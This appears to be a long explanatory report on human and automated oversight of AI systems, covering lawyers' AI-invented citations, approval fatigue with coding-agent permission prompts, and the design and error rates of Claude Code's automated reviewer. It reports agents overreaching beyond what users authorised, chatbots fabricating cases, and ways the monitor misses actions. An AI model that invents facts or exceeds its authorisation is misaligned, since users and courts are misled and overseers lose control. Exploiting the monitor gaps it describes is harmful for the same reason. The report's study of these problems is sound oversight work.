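Approval tiers usually depend on the action. Under a principle called graduated autonomy, approval also depends on the agent's record. People check the agent closely at first, and the company relaxes the requirements as the agent proves reliable. Dayos plans to reconsider its highest tier as safeguards improve. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, has staff vet messages from outsiders before they reach its public-facing agent, and it expects to drop this check as the agent improves.

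This principle conflicts with the warning about low override rates. If reviewers approve 99.9 percent of an agent's actions, a company could conclude either that the agent has earned more freedom or that the reviewers have stopped reading. If it wrongly concludes the first, it would remove a check from an agent that nobody had properly checked. The company therefore needs evidence beyond routine approvals, such as a careful second review of a sample.

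The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm an error would do. If careful reviewers check 300 actions and find no errors, that is reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 actions without finding an error. Success with small refunds would also be weak evidence of success with large ones. The record applies only to a particular version of the agent. IMDA advises that a change of model may call for a full governance review, so a company that replaces its model every few months may have to collect much of this evidence again each time.

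## Lawyers and invented citations: verification left to the user

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents gets none of the checkpoints that Singapore's framework recommends. Any checking before the answer reaches a court is up to the lawyer. Sometimes the answer cites a case that does not exist, with a plausible name and made-up quotations from a judge. Lawyers and engineers call such inventions hallucinations.

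The companies put this division of work in their terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, state, "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Business customers agree in OpenAI's *Business Terms* that they are "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Microsoft's terms for its Copilot chatbot, quoted in TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*, warn users not to rely on Copilot for important advice.

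OpenAI also limits what an individual user can recover from it to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Where the law allows that limit, a lawyer on the free version who loses a client over an invented case could recover at most $100.

### The professional duty to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies US lawyers' existing duties, such as competence and honesty towards the court, to generative AI. Before filing anything, lawyers must review the AI's output, including its citations and legal analysis, and correct the errors. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may check less if their experience with a specialised legal tool gives them good reason to rely on it. This is practical for a busy office, but a long run of correct answers also encourages automation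 bias.

The opinion is advisory, and courts differ on whether to add rules. In 2026 one US state began requiring filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered making filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text, but decided against the rule, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). A certificate may remind a lawyer to check, but the court still has to rely on the lawyer's statement.

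Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, advises lawyers to treat every AI-generated document like a draft from a clerk on their first day and to check every citation. The comparison understates how much checking lawyers must do, since a chatbot writes in a minute a memo that might take a clerk a day.

### What courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 116 cases on 25 May 2025, when Willison (2025) wrote about it, and 1,455 a year later. By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Some of this twentyfold increase in 18 months may come from Charlotin getting better at finding cases.

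The quarterly figures for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, which would end near 200 at that pace. The recent figures may still rise, because Charlotin adds decisions as he finds them. He mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and he told Robert that he does not consider the number of cases large.

Most people who file court papers with invented citations represent themselves. UNC Law Library counted 1,058 US cases by June 2026, about 60 percent from people representing themselves and 40 percent from lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a UK list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes suspected cases. He provisionally attributed 64 percent of the entries to people or companies without a lawyer, or to lawyers acting for themselves. Another 18 percent involved lawyers acting for clients,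 and the rest were mixed or unclear.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked at 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Ninety percent of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. The AI tool was named in only 34 of the cases. Eighteen of those involved ChatGPT, but six involved tools from Westlaw, a specialist legal research service.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing attributed invented quotations to real cases. When he learned of the problem, he only deleted the quotation marks, so the corrected version still misdescribed the decisions. To correct the filing properly, somebody needed to open the decisions and read them. The lawyer had almost certainly been warned about AI, since he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had written rules on AI and trained over 200 staff. The court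 fined him $2,500 and did not sanction the firm.

The other penalty came from a federal judge in New York, who had already ended a case as punishment for a lawyer's false AI-generated citations. In October 2026 the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, as reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. They had done the checking he skipped, and he had given them "the runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

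### What the count leaves out

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records errors that somebody noticed and a court then discussed. It excludes mere allegations, with some exceptions that he decides case by case. It also omits false citations that neither the opponent nor the judge looks up, and those that the lawyer removes before filing.

The number of AI-assisted filings is also missing, so the error rate cannbe calculated from the count of 2,334 bad ones. That count would be a little over 1 percent of 200,000 filings, but about one in 8,600 if there were 20 million. Readers also cannot tell from the count which group makes more mistakes, and Lee gives this warning about his own percentages. Small firms make up most of Pfefferkorn's sample, but she notes that they dominate the profession too.

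To estimate a rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a set of documents, including documents nobody has complained about. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, did this for science, auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Yin conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, and moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the errors. Courts may catch a larger share, since an opposing lawyer has a reason to look. An opponent without a lawyer or a research subscription is less likely to find invented citations.

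### When checking cancels the saving

Whether AI saves a lawyer any time depends on how long the checking takes:

time saved = time by hand − (time with AI + time to check)

In an invented example, a brief with 20 citations takes ten hours to research and write by hand, and one hour with AI before any checking. The total time saved depends heavily on the kind of check.

| What the lawyer checks | Minutes per citation | Total checking time | Time saved |
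|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 9 hours |
| That each case exists | 2 | 40 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| That each case exists and the relevant passage supports the claim | 17 | 5 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| The same, reading every case in full | 27 | 9 hours | None |

If every citation is sound, the lawyer breaks even when checking takes 27 minutes per citation. Bad citations take extra time because the lawyer has to find a replacement or rewrite the argument. If each takes 45 minutes to fix, a lawyer who checks the relevant passages still saves 20 minutes with four bad citations but loses 25 minutes with five.

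When the lawyer writes the brief by hand, the ten hours include reading the cases, and the lawyer verifies each one on finding it. With AI, most of that reading comes at the end, when the brief already looks finished. Skipping it saves more than five hours and usually has no visible consequence. Opinion 512 at least lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for the checking. In its example, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool may charge for that time and for reviewing the draft.

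People without a lawyer may be unable to write a brief themselves, so almost any draft seems better than none. They would also need longer than a lawyer would to check each case, and may not know how to tell a binding decision from an irrelevant one.

### Tools that take over part of the checking

Software can do most of the work of checking that a case exists. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit that publishes court records, runs a free service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. The service flags the citations it cannot find, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Charlotin has built his own reference checker, PelAIkan.

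These checks would wrongly flag a genuine decision that is missing from the database, and they could miss an invented case name attached to another case's real citation unless somebody compares the names.

A lookup service would cut the 40 minutes in the example to almost nothing, and it would catch the errors that courts find easiest to punish. But the lawyer would still have five hours of reading to do, because a lookup does not show whether a case supports the claim it is cited for. Hicks assigns that check to a careful reader. The lawyer can use a citator, a database that tracks how courts have treated earlier cases, to find out whether later courts have overturned a decision. Spotting weak arguments and needless concessions requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

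Another approach is to give the AI a retrieval tool, so that it searches a database of real decisions and writes its answer from what it finds. The Free Law Project offers a connector that lets several AI assistants do this. Retrieval makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misread a real one.

The best-known measurements of such tools are now out of date. Stanford researchers tested legal research products from the GPT-4 period and published the results in 2025. According to UNC Law Library, they found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent for tools with retrieval. DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* reports that in October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that ChatGPT scored 80 percent on a legal research test, against 71 percent for human lawyers. ChatGPT's 20 percent error rate covers wrong answers of every kind, so it does not show how often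 the model invented a case. Models have improved a great deal since then.

In 2026, the legal AI company Harvey published a newer test that examined whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases were real, so confirming that they existed would not have exposed these errors. If errors of this kind are replacing invented citations, Charlotin's count could have fallen partly because opponents and judges find them harder to spot.

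The Vals result also raises Bainbridge's objection that a person cannot usefully monitor a machine that does the job better. The objection is weaker here because a lawyer who would have found a worse answer alone can still open a cited case and see whether it supports the claim. Designers can make this check quicker by linking each claim to the exact passage cited for it. If links cut the reading time per citation from 15 minutes to five, checking 20 citations would take 1 hour 40 minutes instead of five hours. But a passage read out of context can mislead, because it may come from a dissenting judge or from a summary of an argument that the court went on to reject.

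### Who should take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person closest to a failure takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that a human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where attention settled on the operators' mistakes even though the systems' design had helped cause them.

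Parts of this description fit the lawyers. They cannot see why a model invented a case or prevent it from doing so, and the provider's terms leave them with the consequences. Pfefferkorn points out that many of these lawyers work alone with heavy caseloads, and that some companies advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. She wants companies to keep their marketing from overshadowing their disclaimers. Some lawyers may not have chosen to use a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an invented case. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search.

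The counter-argument is that a lawyer's signature has always carried this duty. A lawyer who signs a junior colleague's brief is responsible for its errors, and Pfefferkorn agrees that the signer is ultimately responsible. Lawyers also have far more control than the pilots in Elish's example, who had minutes to understand a failing aircraft. A lawyer can look up a case before the deadline, remove it if they cannot find it, or do the research without AI.

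This is persuasive for a lawyer who had time to check, but less so for one who receives a finished brief just before the deadline. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found in November 2026 that three lawyers had broken professional rules over false AI citations. One was the local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two. The decision held all three lawyers to the duty to check, while taking account of what each could realistically have done.

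Elish's idea fits people without lawyers better than it fits lawyers. They have no professional training, and many use AI because they cannot afford a lawyer. Even so, by the time Bloomberg Government published *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, US courts had imposed monetary sanctions on at least 24 of them for litigating with AI, although Charlotin cautioned that hallucinations were often only one of several reasons for the sanctions.

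The EU's high-risk rules give providers their own oversight duties. Where those rules don't apply, it can take a lawsuit to move any responsibility for oversight from the user to the provider. One insurer has sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

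## Permission prompts in a coding agent: what human approval caught

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before most steps that could change something. These prompts reminded developers to check the agent's actions, whereas a lawyer who uses a chatbot has to remember to check its answer. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic described the prompts as a safe default, but one that kept developers from starting a large task and walking away.

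On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing permission prompts on most plans with an automated reviewer called auto mode. To justify the change, it published figures on how people had answered the prompts and how often they had stopped a dangerous command.

### What a prompt asked the developer to decide

Anthropic's documentation page *Configure permissions* describes the older rules. Claude Code could read files and run harmless commands, such as listing a folder, without approval. It needed approval to edit a file or run any other shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

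A prompt for a shell command shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and the exact command, in this case `npm test`. According to Anthropic, the developer can approve the command once, approve it and no longer be asked about commands that begin the same way, or refuse. Later versions also let the developer approve the command and switch to the automated reviewer.

Choosing "Don't ask again" approved a shell command permanently in that project, but approved file edits only until the end of the session. Tencent's CodeBuddy has the same defaults. Developers could also write rules to allow certain commands, require approval for them every time or forbid them. A ban overrides any permission, even a more specific one. Claude Code enforces these rules itself, so they apply even if the model ignores its instructions.

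Refusing takes slightly more effort than approving. The agent carries on after an approval but normally stops after a refusal without a comment, so a developer who refuses an action but wants the agent to continue has to type a reason. For a developer who answers dozens of prompts a day, even this small effort is a constant incentive to approve.

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent studies the project and proposes a plan before it edits anything. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the developer can approve the plan, with or without reviewing each later edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change.

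### How people used the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these figures:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Users who had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
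| Interactive sessions that started with prompts switched off | 25% |

Five percent of the hand-written rules allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent. An agent that may run any Python program can write one that deletes a folder or uploads a password file without prompting the developer.

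The 62 percent figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who exempted a single test command with people who turned off every prompt. The 25 percent figure is clearer evidence that many developers worked without any approval prompts. Some of them may have been working in a sandbox, where a bad command can do little damage. Anthropic recommends turning prompts off only in such an environment, but its figures do not show how many of these sessions ran in one.

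*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in the file. Because every report involved damage, we can't use them to estimate how often unprompted sessions go wrong.

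### Why a 97 percent approval rate does not prove carelessness

A developer who read every prompt closely might also approve 97 percent of them, because most commands are harmless. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show how closely people review, and the override rate in Singapore's framework has the same weakness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in tests from March 2026, the automated reviewer stopped 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. If dangerous actions are rare, such a reviewer would approve more than 99 percent of all actions, a higher rate than the human users'.

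People also refuse commands that are not dangerous. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 3 percent of prompts that Claude Code users refused may therefore include many misguided commands and few dangerous ones.

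Anthropic contrasts the 3 percent with the 39 percent of plans that users rejected, and suggests that people examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but the gap would exist even if they read both with equal care, because "No, keep planning" is the normal way to ask for a revision and a plan for a whole feature contains far more to disagree with than one command. The comparison does show that users are willing to say no when the proposal is readable and an objection will improve the result.

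In March, Anthropic put the approval rate at 93 percent. The rate may have risen to 97 percent by August because people were paying less attention, the agent had improved, or the mix of users had changed.

### What developers say about their own habits

Some developers recognise approval fatigue in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

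However, 76.6 percent said that they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If this is true, inattention to routine prompts matters less, because people still pay attention to the dangerous ones.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives less reason for confidence. Sixty-four percent of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. Thirty-six percent did so for access to the internet or connected tools, and 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager therefore cannot assume that a developer who reviews code carefully also reads the prompts carefully.

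Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it is probably not just that heavy users hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

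Some developers may be replacing approval with monitoring. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Monitoring can work when a task drifts slowly off course, but a command that deletes a database in a second finishes before the user can interrupt it.

The best evidence of a change over time comes from people who review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* found that as reviewers gained experience with agents' code, they approved it more often and wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Improvements in the agents' code could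 explain part of the change.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure what human approval catches, researchers have to plant commands they know are dangerous and count the refusals. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording.

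Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

Of the 1,053 commands that should have been stopped, the testers stopped 143 (13.6 percent) and the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89 percent).

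Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the automated reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands (937 minus 800, or 143 minus 6), and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
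| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the automated reviewer could veto a command, together they would stop 943, only six more than the automated reviewer alone. That would raise the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If each session had 50 prompts and each prompt took five seconds to answer, the testers would have spent 73 hours answering prompts to add those six catches, or about 12 hours per catch.

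The human check adds less than its own catch rate suggests. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, but would have stopped about 17 if they had caught these at the same rate as the rest. Commands that got past the automated reviewer were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

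This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the command at random. If it did not, the late group could contain more testers who reached 50 prompts because they clicked quickly. Dozens of harmless prompts may also have taught the testers that they had nothing to worry about in this environment. Mackworth's radar observers lost only about 10 percent of their accuracy in half an hour, so tiredness alone may not explain a fall from 17 to 5 percent.

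### How much weight the result can bear

With over a thousand testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is only about two percentage points. The larger concern is that the project was artificial and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Developers protecting their own work would probably stop more.

On the other hand, two features of the study would lead it to overstate how much people catch in ordinary use. People who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Many real accidents are less obvious. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete the shared copies too. An approval prompt for that command would have looked like part of the task the user had requested.

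Anthropic also had an interest in the study's outcome. It commissioned the study, sells the product that did better, and published the result in its announcement of that product's new role. The announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was or repeat the test.

It also leaves out how many harmless commands the testers refused. A tester who refused everything would have caught every planted command but got no work done. The automated reviewer's 0.4 percent false-alarm rate from March suggests that it did not beat the testers by refusing indiscriminately, though that figure comes from different actions and an earlier version.

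Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who follows the security of coding agents, found the main result believable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agreed that the automated reviewer is better than constant requests for approval. He also pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the reviewer resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

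The result applies to typical users clicking through permission prompts. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Tests in which people caught more

In two independent experiments, people stopped a much larger share of bad requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people who work outside the software industry, 34 of whom approved or denied all 18 actions that an assistant proposed during a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks, and the participants blocked 59.6 percent of these. They were strictest about a public post saying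 that the user was travelling, which 7 of the 34 approved, and most lenient about a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 approved.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better permission prompt helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoice data. Even someone who read the prompt carefully could not detect the problem, because the evidence is in earlier steps.

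The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four designs and showed each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Those given the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a full log of events approved 32.5 percent. The fullest design organised the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, and people using it approved 24.2 percent. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and the further drop from 32.5 to 24.2 percent could be chance.

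| Test | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 per coding session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but two differences probably matter a lot. Volunteers in the smaller experiments only had to judge requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to write software and the prompts interrupted them. Bad requests were also common in the smaller experiments, and people are worse at detecting signals that are rare. Anthropic's set-up is closer to ordinary work with a coding agent in both respects. The 13.6 percent is best read as a result for that set-up, not as a fixed limit on what people can notice.

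Better prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the fullest one. Volunteers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8 percent instead of 91.7 percent. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27, so a company that wants people to read fuller prompts has to send fewer of them.

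### A model of a reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan gives a formula for how the number of requests might affect a reviewer:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

- ℓ is the load, the number of requests the person has reviewed so far, counting the current one.
- r(ℓ) is the reviewer's reliability at that load, the probability of stopping a dangerous action.
- C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention declines.
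- The slope is how much reliability each further request costs.
- r_min is the lowest level to which reliability can fall.

With a capacity of 25, a slope of 0.02 and a minimum of 0.2, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls to 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6 by request 45, and stays at 0.2 from request 65 onward.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, and the system sends all 100 to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25. Over the next 40, the miss rate climbs from 2 to 80 percent, averaging 41 percent, and it stays at 80 percent for the last 35. Overall, the reviewer misses about 44 percent of the dangerous actions.

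Suppose instead that a filter sends 40 of the 100 actions to the reviewer, including 90 percent of the dangerous ones, and the other 60 run without review. The reviewer now finishes before getting very tired and misses only 6 percent of the dangerous actions among the 40.

| | All 100 actions sent | 40 actions sent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions the filter lets through | 0% | 10% |
| Dangerous actions the reviewer misses | 44% | 5% (6% of the remaining 90%) |
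| Total missed | 44% | 15% |

The person reviews fewer than half as many actions, and the system misses about a third as many dangerous ones. But if the 40 actions the filter sends include less than about 59 percent of the dangerous ones, the system does worse than if the person had reviewed everything.

Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 deliberately difficult actions, using a language model's scores as the filter. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64 percent of the actions to the reviewer and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72 percent of the actions to the reviewer.

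Turan assumed the curve's shape and numbers rather than fitting them to observations of real reviewers. Anthropic's finding that testers did worse after 50 prompts is consistent with the curve, though the reservations about how the vendor placed the commands still apply.

The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is too generous. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. Yan's participants missed four in ten overreaching actions in a session of 18 prompts, which is below the example's capacity of 25. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight routine actions itself and left people only ten to decide, including all seven bad ones. Cutting this already small load did not make people stricter. They blocked 53.9 percent of the bad actions, no more than the people who decided all 18.

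A weak reviewer removes almost all of the filter's benefit. If the filter forwards 90 percent of dangerous actions to someone who stops 17 percent of what arrives, the system misses about 85 percent of them. If the filter blocked those actions without asking anyone, the system would miss only 10 percent.

But that would also block harmless work. If 10 of the 100 actions are dangerous, the 40 that the filter flags include 9 dangerous and 31 harmless ones, so it would stop about a third of all harmless actions. Few developers would accept that. A person needs to review what such a crude filter flags, and software can take over the decision only if its false-alarm rate is far lower.

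## An automated reviewer in place of permission prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer makes most permission decisions. It blocks harmless work far less often than the crude filter in the last example, so it can refuse an action without asking a person. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, the company intended it for people who had already turned off permission prompts and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort. Five months later, Anthropic made it the default for most subscribers, including those who had been answering the prompts.

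### Which actions reach the reviewer

Claude Code deals with each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. It applies the developer's own rules, blocking commands they have forbidden and running those they have narrowly permitted, such as `npm test`. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one for any Python command.
2. It lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder.
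3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including other shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Edits inside the project skip review because checking each one would slow down ordinary coding and developers can inspect and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of every file. This safeguard works only if the developer uses version control and reads the changes. Edits to especially sensitive files, such as those that set the agent's own permissions, still go to the reviewer.

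### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer. For example, an agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier.

Claude Code also keeps the reviewer from seeing what the agent's tools return, such as the text of a web page. Attackers can hide instructions in such material, a technique called prompt injection. A separate program scans it and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

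Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. The design Anthropic chose also has a drawback. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

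### Two stages, and how the reviewer reads intent

A fast stage checks the action and outputs only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. The action runs unless this stage flags it, in which case the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The reasoning stage can therefore reverse a mistaken block, but it does not review dangerous actions that the fast stage let through.

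The reviewer has to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Asking the agent to clean up the repository does not authorise a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, although according to Anthropic, asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

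An approval normally covers one action, but the reviewer enforces a prohibition such as "don't push" until the user lifts it. The reviewer finds the prohibition by rereading the conversation, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any prohibition that must stay in force.

Agents can also pass work to other agents, which creates a problem for a reviewer that relies on the user's messages. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, so every task looks as if a user had requested it. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It also checks each action the second agent takes, and then the finished work, in case hostile text misled that agent during the task. If the final check finds a problem, the reviewer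 attaches a warning to the second agent's report but still delivers it.

### What happens after a refusal

After a refusal, the agent learns the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue, usually without the developer having to do anything. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on Anthropic's website, describes a system that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the rest to a person. Auto mode interrupts people much less, but the agent often chooses the alternative to a refused action itself.

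If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. At the false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent that Anthropic measured in March, a session of harmless work would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 reviewed actions. Three false alarms in a row would almost never happen by chance, but false alarms tend to cluster. For example, an agent that needs a company server the reviewer doesn't recognise will be refused each time it tries to use it.

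In March, if a run reached the limit with nobody present to ask, Claude Code ended it. Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This prevents false alarms from ending an overnight job, but it also lets an agent keep running when it repeatedly attempts things it should not do.

### The error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured false alarms on its sample of 10,000 staff actions and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5 percent and a miss rate of 6.6 percent. Adding the reasoning stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

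Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous:

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions stopped, out of 9,980 | 848 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 20 | 1.3 on average | 3.4 on average |

The reasoning stage avoids about 800 unnecessary stops but lets through about two additional dangerous actions. That tradeoff is good for a prototype, where a developer can restore whatever the agent breaks, but may be bad for a live payment system.

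The 17 percent figure comes from nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent, or between two and six of the 20 dangerous actions. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic tuned the fast stage on the same 52 cases, which may make its results look better than they would on new ones.

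In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force push. Anthropic had not found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this with acceptable tradeoffs.

### OpenAI's version for Codex

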